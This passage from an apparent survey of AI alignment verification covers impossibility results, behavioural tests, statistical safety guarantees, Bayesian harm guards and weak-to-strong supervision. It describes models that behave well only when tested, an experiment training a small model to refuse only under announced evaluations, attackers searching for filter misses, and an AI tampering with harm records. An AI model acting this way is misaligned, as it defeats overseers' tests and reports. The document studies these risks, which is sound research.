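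Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. Pérez-Acle does not claim that deployed agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones, and it may admit or reject the other harmless programs. This weaker requirement is the direct reply to Rice's theorem. Programmers can write in a restricted form that makes safety easy to prove, and the narrower guarantees in the next section build on the same idea.

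### From all programs to one model

A language model is much more limited than an arbitrary program. It has fixed weights, computes with finite precision and reads a bounded amount of text, so it does a bounded amount of computation for each token and then stops. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Nobody could try them all, but Rice's theorem does not apply to the model because the list is finite.

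Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts this for deployed models and relies instead on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. No method can therefore do it efficiently for every network unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is wrong. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a newer result by Bergsträßer and colleagues about a simplified version of the transformer, the network design behind language models. They showed that the memory needed to check simple properties of these networks can grow exponentially.

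Both results show that every method must be slow on some networks as the networks get larger, but not that any particular network is hard to check. For a single model, the correct verdict is either yes or no, and it may have a short proof. Großmann argues that alignment is not solvable in general, but accepts that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. However, developers can't easily choose a network that is simple to check, because training produces billions of weights that nobody designed to be checkable. A programmer, by contrast, can write a sorting program together with a proof that it sorts every list.

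Undecidability matters again when a model is part of a larger system. Many AI agents write and run programs, and those programs can be as general as the ones Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has to judge.

### Two broader claims

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that perfectly safe machine learning is a logical contradiction. People use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a task, but in Yao's view a model can only learn a rule safely from examples that cover every case, which would require knowing the complete rule in advance. Yao's argument ignores generalisation. OpenAI's reward models, for instance, predicted the choices of raters whose judgments they had not seen in training. They made many mistakes, but those mistakes don't show that perfectly safe learning is logically contradictory.

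Yao claims five more impossibilities: safe policies take up zero volume in the space of all policies, checking safety is coNP-complete, there can never be enough data on rare disasters, safety rules contain more information than a network can store, and training for capability works against safety. The assumptions are demanding, since an agent counts as safe only if someone has proved that it will not cause catastrophic harm on any possible input, and the network is assumed to be flexible enough to compute any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs. Zero volume is also a poor measure of how hard something is to find. A line has zero area, but anyone can find a point on it by solving its equation. The storage claim conflicts with Yao's description of safety elsewhere in the paper as "a highly compressible concept". Whether training for capability works against safety is an empirical question.

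Yao concludes that no AI system can be safety-critical in the engineering sense. But Agarwal notes that existing solvers, which take exponential time in the worst case, are practical for moderate-sized networks such as embedded controllers.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev (2025) claims to extend Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI guardrails. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. Vassilev concludes that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt. The proof takes a forbidden prompt $x$ and considers the statement that every program that prints $x$ is longer than $n$ bits. If a checker could prove such statements for large $n$, a program shorter than $n$ bits could search for the first such proof and print the prompt it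 concerns, which would contradict the statement just proved.

But this unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, which has no bearing on whether the prompt is forbidden. If a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb", a simple text search enforces it without error, even though nobody can prove how incompressible most of the long forbidden prompts are. Vassilev's proof also uses a procedure that goes through all the forbidden prompts, and anyone with that procedure could build a perfect filter from it. A second theorem, for finite context windows, has the same gap. In one case of its proof, the statement about compression is false, so a checker that doesn't confirm it is working correctly. Vassilev's practical advice, to keep searching for new attacks and add rules against them, doesn't depend on either theorem.

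### Models that behave well when tested

Even a simple model can mislead someone who sees only its answers. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that behavioural tests cannot establish whether a model is aligned under three conditions:

- The evaluator observes the model in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible models include some that change their behaviour in response to cues that distinguish tests from ordinary use.
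- Two of the possible models behave identically in every tested interaction and differently elsewhere.

Two such models produce the same test data with the same probabilities, so no analysis of the data can tell them apart, however much is collected from the same tests. The proof is short because the last condition assumes most of the conclusion. How much the result matters in practice depends on how probable the test-aware model was before testing.

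Suppose that, judging from its training, a model has a 90% chance of being aligned, a 9% chance of misbehaving openly, and a 1% chance of misbehaving only when nobody is testing it. If it passes a test that catches all open misbehaviour, the chance that it is aligned rises to 98.9%. Santos-Grueiro agrees that behavioural tests are useful in this way. But the odds of alignment against test-aware misbehaviour stay at 90 to 1, however many such tests the model passes.

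In a simulation by Santos-Grueiro, agents crossed a grid containing deadly lava. During tests, guardrails always marked the bridge. A careful agent failed in 0.009% of 100,000 test runs, and an agent that took a risky shortcut whenever it saw few guardrails failed in 0.008%. In a setting where guardrails appeared only half the time, the careful agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the shortcut-taking agent in 48.4%.

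Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to print "REFUSE" if its system prompt announced an evaluation and "COMPLY" if it announced ordinary use. After about 1,500 examples, it chose the right label every time on new user prompts. The experiment shows that developers can train such a switch with little training, but not that one will appear without deliberate training. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model printed the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and just one of those was "COMPLY". There is some evidence that training can also affect behavior on evaluations less deliberately. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and co-workers in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks.

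One remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. Let $I$ be the information that the model's input carries about whether it is in a test, measured in natural-log units, with tests and ordinary use equally likely. Santos-Grueiro shows that

$$V \le \sqrt{2I},$$

where $V$ is the largest possible difference between testing and ordinary use in the probability of any kind of response. If $I$ is 0.005, even a perfect guesser could recognise a test at most 55% of the time, and $V$ is at most 0.1. A response that the model gives 20% of the time in tests must then appear between 10% and 30% of the time in ordinary use. Like other average-case guarantees, this one can miss rare failures. Misbehaving in one conversation in a million requires almost no information about which conversations are tests.

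Agarwal combines a similar argument with the hardness results above into a "trilemma", in which no procedure can at once certify every aligned model, reject every misaligned one and run quickly. In Agarwal's example, a model receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The model counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values. A tester who tries $n$ inputs leaves an untested gap at least $1/(n+1)$ wide. If the 0.05 cutoff lies in that gap, a tester who never certifies a misaligned model must reject some aligned ones.

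In the same example, a verifier that can read the model's one parameter avoids the problem by comparing that parameter with 0.05. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the whole model, but the proof treats a fast verifier as if it could only query the model. One of Agarwal's experiments uses a method that reads the weights of a small network and covers infinitely many inputs in one calculation. The method certified up to 49% of the region in question and was inconclusive from 64% upwards.

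Santos-Grueiro also recommends evidence from inside the model. Two models that give the same answers may compute them differently, and an auditor could then tell them apart by their internal states. In the lava simulation, an auditor might see that one agent's route depends on the guardrails. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools can do this reliably for language models. States recorded during tests are a finite sample, so two models could in principle share them and still differ on untested prompts. The weights determine the response to every prompt, so an auditor who has them has all the evidence about the model's behaviour, but still has to work out what billions of numbers imply. Training records can sometimes settle the matter more easily. An auditor who looked at the examples used to train Santos-Grueiro's model would have found the switch at once.

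## The case that narrower guarantees can be proved

The theorems about gatekeepers and filters rule out a check that works for every program or every hidden request. Researchers can prove narrower guarantees, which are often enough for developers. For example, they can prove a limit on how often one model fails on ordinary prompts, or that a system never returns an output that a particular test rejects. Each guarantee depends on something outside the proof, such as a sample of prompts, a learned cost model or a description of the world.

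### What clean tests prove

If a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that $n$ independently drawn prompts produce no failure is $(1-p)^n$. For small $p$, this equals 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because $\log 0.05$ is about −3. If $n$ tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about $3/n$. Ten thousand tests without a failure still allow a rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Certifying a rate below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

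In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is slightly generous, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, and the 95% upper bound is three per million miles. They add that the conclusion may stop holding if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

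Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a failure is extremely rare. American aviation guidance aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses this figure as an analogy for AI, though not as a target. Showing this by flying would take three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers therefore test components and reason about how they combine. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. A few thousand tests of each can then replace three million tests of the pair. But two filters trained on the same examples are likely to miss the same things, in which case they will fail together far more often than this calculation predicts.

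### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test that records only whether a reply was harmful doesn't show how likely a harmful reply was. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will probably look safe in a single test, but its elicitation probability is 0.001. Even much smaller probabilities matter when there are many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

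To predict the worst prompts in a large deployment from a small test, Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They assume that, for large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\, n^{-k},$$

and estimate $c$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose that $Q(100)$ is $10^{-8}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-4}$. Each tenfold increase in $n$ halves the exponent, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the worst prompt in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for the worst in 100,000. A behaviour that a test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss could then be a routine response to some prompt in actual use.

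The researchers tried this on Claude models from 2024, using automatically generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest. When they forecast how many prompts would exceed a given risk level, the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method.

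Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes little computation. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

Unlike the $3/n$ rule, the method gives an estimate without a proven margin of error. It assumes that the riskiest prompts in the test follow the same smooth trend as those in deployment. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase would break the trend, because a test without that phrase wouldn't reveal the risk. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of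 1,000, while popular models process billions of requests a day.

### Setting a threshold on held-out data

Sampling can also determine how strict a safeguard should be. Suppose a filter gives each reply a risk score and blocks those above a cut-off. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, chooses the cut-off from calibration data, meaning labelled cases that nobody used to train the filter. If the calibration data are $n$ harmful replies and the developer will accept a miss rate of $\alpha$, the method picks the least strict setting for which

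$$\frac{\text{number of misses} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 999 harmful replies and a 1% limit, the filter may miss up to nine of them. The probability that the next harmful reply gets through is then at most 1%, however poor the risk scores are. If the scores are useless, the filter meets the limit by blocking nearly everything.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Suppose the cut-off were chosen using all 1,000 cases, so that the filter missed at most ten. The new case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being a miss would be at most 1%. The real procedure can't use the new case, but the added 1 in the formula counts it as a miss, which makes the chosen cut-off at least as strict. A stricter filter never misses more cases, so the bound still holds.

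Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the same result for any loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the setting becomes stricter. If stricter settings can increase the loss, the guarantee can fail almost completely. This might happen with a safeguard that rewrites replies, if heavier rewriting introduces new errors. Developers can restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any stricter one, but this may make the safeguard very cautious.

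The bound applies to an average over both the new case and the choice of calibration data. In an experiment on finding polyps in images of the gut, the limit was 10%, and the share of polyp pixels missed averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so the share probably exceeded 10% in many of the splits. The method also needs at least 999,999 calibration cases to guarantee a limit of one in a million, unless the filter blocks everything.

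An adaptive adversary breaks exchangeability. Suppose the calibrated filter misses nine harmful replies in 1,000. An attacker who tries a few hundred prompts will probably find one that works and can then send it repeatedly, succeeding nearly 100% of the time. The new cases then depend on the filter's weaknesses, unlike the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe extensions to changing data and adversarial risks, but any such guarantee must restrict how future cases can differ from past ones, because we can't infer anything about arbitrary new cases from the calibration data.

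### Safety limits in feedback training

Feedback training can include a similar statistical test. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness. They divide the available prompts into two sets. With the first set, they train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a limit $\tau$. With the second set, they test the result. The model passes if

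$$\bar{c} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau,$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cost of its replies to $m$ test prompts, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ depends on the required confidence. If it fails, the procedure returns no model. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and 90% confidence, the added margin is 0.20, so a model needs an average cost of −0.20 or lower to pass with a limit of zero.

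Chittepu and colleagues prove that the procedure has at most a $\delta$ chance, here 10%, of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. They assume that the average cost on the test prompts is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The guarantee covers only one attempt. If a developer trained ten unsafe models and tested each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 65%.

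In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the procedure never returned a model that exceeded the limit. By the $3/n$ rule, 30 trials without a failure are just enough to support a failure rate below 10%, though the trials reused the same data and so were not fully independent. The procedure also did not make the model less useful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 compared replies from a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way with replies from one trained by an earlier method, Safe RLHF. It rated the first model's replies more helpful 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

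The guarantee covers only the average cost, so a model can pass even if some of its replies are seriously harmful. If 99% of replies have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49 and the model passes. A more basic problem is that zero has no fixed meaning, because the cost model, like any Bradley–Terry model, learns only differences. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful replies and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so a developer must establish separately that a cost of zero marks the boundary of acceptable harm.

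### Building the property in

Statistical guarantees give little assurance about an input that nobody sampled. Another approach is to design a system so that a property holds for every input. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary program is aligned. They propose starting with a finite set of components known to have a desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

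The main example is halting, or finishing after a finite number of steps. One layer of a standard neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers halts. The designer can then add a judge, a function that approves or rejects each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default that the judge is known to approve, so no unapproved output can reach the user, whatever the prompt.

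This is a worst-case guarantee, and its proof takes only a few lines because all the difficult checking is left to the judge. If the judge only checks that a medical model's output is between 0 and 1, the guarantee covers only that, and the probability may still be badly wrong. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. Halting alone doesn't prevent harm either, since a program can do something terrible in its first step and then stop.

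Dalrymple and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want guarantees about an AI's effects in the world as well as its outputs. Their "guaranteed safe AI" programme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what will happen if the AI takes a given action. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not. Engineers already use this approach for aircraft controllers and for collision avoidance in robots, where the surroundings are fairly predictable and the forbidden outcomes are easy to define.

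The verifier is the easiest part to trust, because a simple program can check a formal proof even if a powerful AI wrote it. But how well the proof applies to the real world depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For an error rate of one in 1,000 and a plan of 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%. Even a complete theory of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that are not contained in physical laws alone.

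Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. However, the people who must audit such a model might not understand it, even if the AI can use it. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that accuracy and interpretability may conflict, especially for models of human behaviour. They suggest proving safety for every behaviour in a broad set instead of predicting what people will do. The proof then needs a weaker assumption about human behaviour, but a broader set leaves fewer useful actions that the verifier can approve.

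The specification must be trusted too. The requirement that a drone stay inside a given area is easy to state formally, but "never give harmful advice" is hard to state formally because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

### A cautious guard

If nobody knows which world model is correct, a guard can consider several. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start with a collection of theories about the world, each with a prior probability, and update the probabilities as data arrive. The guard keeps a set of plausible theories and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. Averaging the predictions would be risky because the true theory might be in the minority.

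To form the set, it ranks the theories by current probability and includes each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory never leaves the set. In that case, the guard never underestimates the danger of an action, even if the data come from changing circumstances.

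Suppose three theories have current probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the probabilities of harm they predict for some action are 0.001, 0.02 and 0.6. The weighted average of these predictions is 0.009. With $\alpha = 0.05$, only the first two theories are in the set, and the guard's estimate is 0.02. But if the true theory had a prior probability of 0.2 and the developer wants 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.01. At $\alpha = 0.005$, the third theory enters the set and the estimate rises to 0.6, so the guard will probably block the action.

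This caution reduced the agent's reward in a simulation of 10,000 games. In each game, the agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and an explosion ended the game if a reward was too high. With a very small $\alpha$, the guard blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guard performed about as well as one that averaged the theories. With 1,024 equally likely reward patterns, the theorem guarantees 90% confidence only if $\alpha$ is below about one in 10,000.

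The bound requires the collection to include the true theory with a prior probability above zero. That theory must also define harm correctly. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in whether "harm" means that harm happened or that someone recorded it. The data can't distinguish them while the records are accurate. If an AI tampers with the records, later data will favour the wrong theory. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories are very likely to remain in the set until the tampering begins, so a guard that counts tampering as harm could block the first attempt.

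Computing the probabilities exactly is impossible for realistic collections of theories, so a neural network would have to approximate them. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for its errors and how to prevent the agent from finding loopholes in the estimate.

### Safety cases

No single guarantee covers everything, so some researchers want developers to combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of high-risk systems to have to make such a case, as makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. A safety case can include theorems alongside test results, forecasts and descriptions of safeguards. Reviewers can then challenge any assumption that connects them, such as the assumption that two filters fail independently. In September 2026, OpenAI called for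 safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A developer could meet that demand without proving any theorem about its model.

A safety case therefore depends on the people who review it. Navaie argues that researchers should treat each safety claim as a conjecture that must survive serious attempts to refute it, and proposes a code of practice that makes claims easier to audit but doesn't certify any system as safe. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small, and Navaie alone classified the papers, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with such checks is 28%.

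| Guarantee | Quantity | Main assumption | Known way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test sample | Upper bound on the failure rate | Tests are independent and resemble actual use | Users or attackers send different prompts |
| Extreme-value forecast | Estimated risk of the worst prompts | The trend among the riskiest test prompts continues | A rare trigger is absent from the test |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss on the next case | Future cases are exchangeable with calibration cases | An attacker searches for the filter's misses |
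| Constrained feedback training | Probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds a limit | The cost model and its zero point are right, and prompts do not change | A low average hides a few very harmful replies |
| Output judge | Every output passes the judge | The judge recognises harm | The judge approves a harmful output |
| Proof from a world model | Proof of safety, or a bound on the probability of a violation | The world model and specification are right | Reality departs from the model |
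| Bayesian harm bound | Upper bound on an action's probability of harm | The true theory has a prior probability above zero | The true theory is missing, or the approximation is wrong |

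## The case that weak supervision is enough

Most of the guarantees in the previous section need someone who can recognise harmful outputs to label calibration data, train a cost model or write a judge. Nobody can do this reliably for work that people can't evaluate. Burns and colleagues argue that flawed labels may still be enough, because a pretrained model already represents many of the tasks people care about. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only need to indicate that this is the distinction the model should use.

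### Why a student need not learn its supervisor's errors

Random errors in the labels do little harm if there are enough labels. Suppose 1,000 similar questions all have the answer "yes", and a supervisor gets a random 400 of them wrong. A student can't predict which labels are wrong, so its best estimate for every question is a 60% chance of "yes". If it always gives the more likely answer, it is right every time, even though only 60% of its labels were correct.

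Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose the supervisor labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and mislabels every sarcastic one. More sarcastic reviews would only add more wrong labels. Training then favours a student that learns to predict the supervisor's labels over one that learns to recognise favourable reviews, since only the first can fit the labels perfectly. The hope is that recognising favourable reviews is much easier to learn, because pretraining has already given the student a representation of favourable opinion but not of a smaller network's mistakes.

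Burns and colleagues tested both kinds of error on science questions. In one experiment, the supervisors used only some of the internal features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their errors exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than they were. In another, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as those supervisors' labels, and the student became far more accurate than its training labels. A student's performance therefore depends on the kind of errors in its labels as well as their number.

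### The experiment

The main experiment has four steps:

1. Divide a set of examples into two halves, and fine-tune the weak supervisor, a small pretrained model, on the first half with correct labels.
2. Use the weak supervisor to label the second half.
3. Fine-tune the strong student, a large pretrained model, on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the strong ceiling.

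The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and a student that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

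The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. The weakest supervisors were roughly as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, and the strongest student was GPT-4. These are 2023 models, far less capable than today's. While developing their methods, the researchers set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks, which reduced the risk of choosing methods that worked only on the cases they had seen.

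The table gives the results of naive training, in which the student simply learns from the weak labels.

| Setting | What the model predicts | PGR with naive training | PGR as the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Yes-or-no answers on topics such as ethics, science and sentiment | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
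| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; above 40% for some small gaps | Falls |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which of two replies people preferred | Usually about 10%; almost never above 20% | Roughly constant |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination of model sizes. But on chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same large model without fine-tuning, so training on weak labels had hurt their performance on a task they could already partly do.

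The weakest results were for reward modelling, the closest of the three settings to alignment practice. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for models much more capable than people unless researchers improve it. Their case that weak supervision is enough therefore depends on those improvements.

### Rewarding the student's own confidence

The most successful remedy, the confidence loss, changes the labels that the student trains on. Let $f_w$ be the supervisor's probability that the answer to a question is "yes", and let $\hat{f}$ be the student's own answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The student trains towards

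$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w + \alpha \hat{f}.$$

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Naive training pulls the student down towards 0.3, so it may switch to "no". With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.65, which makes the student less confident but leaves its answer unchanged. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is 0.825, so training makes the student slightly more confident in "yes", even though its supervisor's answer is "no".

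The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the student can learn what the task is from the labels before its own answers count for much. The researchers also set the rounding cut-off so that exactly half of the student's answers in each batch count as "yes", because about half of the correct answers are "yes". Without such a rule, a student could reinforce its own confidence by answering "yes" to everything.

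The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. The method made small students slightly worse, perhaps because they have less knowledge, and it reinforces confident answers whether they are right or wrong. Burns and colleagues report that it also failed on the ChatGPT preference data.

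Even when nearly 80% of the performance gap was recovered, a considerable shortfall remained. GPT-4 trained this way by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the language tasks.

### When to stop training

With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible student that fits the weak labels perfectly will copy its supervisor, and its PGR will be zero. The gains from naive training therefore depend on stopping before that happens. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen every training example once. The student was learning its supervisor's pattern of errors rather than memorising examples, since it had seen none of them twice.

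To measure the damage from training too long on weak labels, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to find the best point to stop. On the language tasks, this raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 compared with stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. On reward modelling, the gain was about 5 points. Nobody could do this in practice, because a developer with enough correct labels wouldn't need the weak supervisor, but the result shows that a better stopping rule would help. The confidence loss already provides part of the benefit, and when it was used, stopping at the best point added only about 5 points for large gaps on the language tasks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes from theory that strong models should not train too long on weak labels.

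Larger students also agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, even though larger networks can fit arbitrary labels more easily. This is some of the best evidence for the elicitation argument, because if students only imitated their supervisors, larger students should have imitated them more closely.

### Smaller steps and more relevant text

Bootstrapping replaces one large gap between supervisor and student with several small ones. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels fresh data for a larger one still. The chess experiments used two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step. The PGR rose, especially for the largest students. This makes sense for chess, where naive training worked well across small gaps and badly across large ones. Bootstrapping helped only a little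 on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where the PGR did not fall as the gap grew.

For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues instead tried to make the task more prominent in the student's internal representations. Before training on the weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, including the replies people had ranked worst, without seeing the rankings. This generative fine-tuning raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the model used as the strong ceiling received the same extra training. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, it brought the PGR to about 30–40%. The text may have helped in an unintended way. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, and learning to write like them might make it easier for the student to recognise good replies.

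Many other ideas failed, including stronger weight decay, added label noise and training the student to answer rephrased questions consistently. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate.

A separate test shows that naive training on weak labels can improve a student's internal representations more than its answers. The researchers used correct labels to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. On a selection of language tasks, probes were 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate on a model first fine-tuned on weak labels. A model fully fine-tuned on correct labels was 82% accurate. The weakly fine-tuned model's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's, so the model represented some correct answers that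 it didn't give.

### Two differences from supervision by people

Burns and colleagues describe two important ways in which their experiment may make the problem look easier than it is.

The first is that the tasks may have appeared in the models' pretraining data. That data was written by people, and it included chess games by fairly strong players and internet forum discussions of simple science questions. For the largest models, five worked examples in the prompt often did nearly as well as fine-tuning on correct labels, which suggests that the relevant knowledge was easy to elicit. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to elicit.

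To check this, the researchers used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for two DINO models, which had learned from images without category labels. They trained only a linear probe on each model's internal representations.

| Student model | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
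| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet, so weak labels can elicit a distinction that a model has never seen named. (The second student gained more accuracy but has a lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher.) However, the test covers categories that people recognise easily, so it doesn't show that weak labels can elicit knowledge beyond human understanding.

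The other difference is that future models may be much better at imitating their supervisors. GPT-4's pretraining did not teach it to predict a smaller network's mistakes, but predicting what people will write requires predicting their mistakes too. A future model may therefore learn human errors easily.

Burns and colleagues tried an extreme version of this by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question ("I think this is correct. What do you think?"), so the student could match the supervisor's labels by repeating the opinion. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with naive training and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss, though the confidence loss still helped on several tasks. No real supervisor would write the label into the question, but the test shows that the gains can almost disappear when imitation is easy. A later section covers tests of both differences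 on newer models.

### A model that says what people would believe

The worry about imitation predates the OpenAI experiments. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set it out in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). By their definition, a model has latent knowledge of a fact if it uses the fact internally to make predictions, whether or not it reports the fact.

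In ARC's main example, a diamond sits in a vault full of cameras, and an AI predicts what the cameras will show. The diamond could stay where it is, or a thief could take it and tamper with the cameras so that they show the same images. People looking at the images can't tell which happened, but the AI may represent the difference because it models the events that produce the images. ARC wants to train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" using that representation.

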